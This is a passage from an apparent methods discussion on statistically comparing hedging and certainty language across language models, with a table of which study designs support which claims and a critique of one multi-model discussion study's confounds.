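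The margins of error must also account for dependence between messages. The 125,000 messages come from only 500 comments, and messages in the same discussion influence each other. Treating them as independent would make chance differences look real. Researchers can avoid this by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole comments, with all their discussions, and measuring how much the result varies.

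### Which claims each design permits

| Design | Claim that a difference can support |
|---|---|
| Different questions or different kinds of text | The two sets of texts differ in wording. |
| Same questions and kind of text, one word list | Model A used more of the listed words than model B. |
| The same, with question effects, length and two lists | Model A hedges more densely than model B on such questions, and neither length nor the choice of list explains it. |
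| The same, with human ratings of a sample | Model A sounds less sure to readers. |
| Graded answers and scores standardised within each model | Hedging more than usual is a better sign of error in one model than in the other. |
| One model before and after a change in training or prompt | The change altered how the model writes. |
| The same, with a separate measure of internal confidence | The change in wording did or did not go with a change in confidence. |

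Every round of the 7,500 discussions concerned the same pool of comments, so the rise in scores across rounds supports the claim that later messages contained more certainty expressions relative to hedges. The evidence for the ranking of the models is weaker because DeepSeek's messages included thinking text, and Mistral seems to have taken part only in the groups of five, while the two Llama models took part in groups of every size. Scoring DeepSeek's messages without the thinking text and comparing all five models only within the groups of five would make the ranking much easier to interpret.
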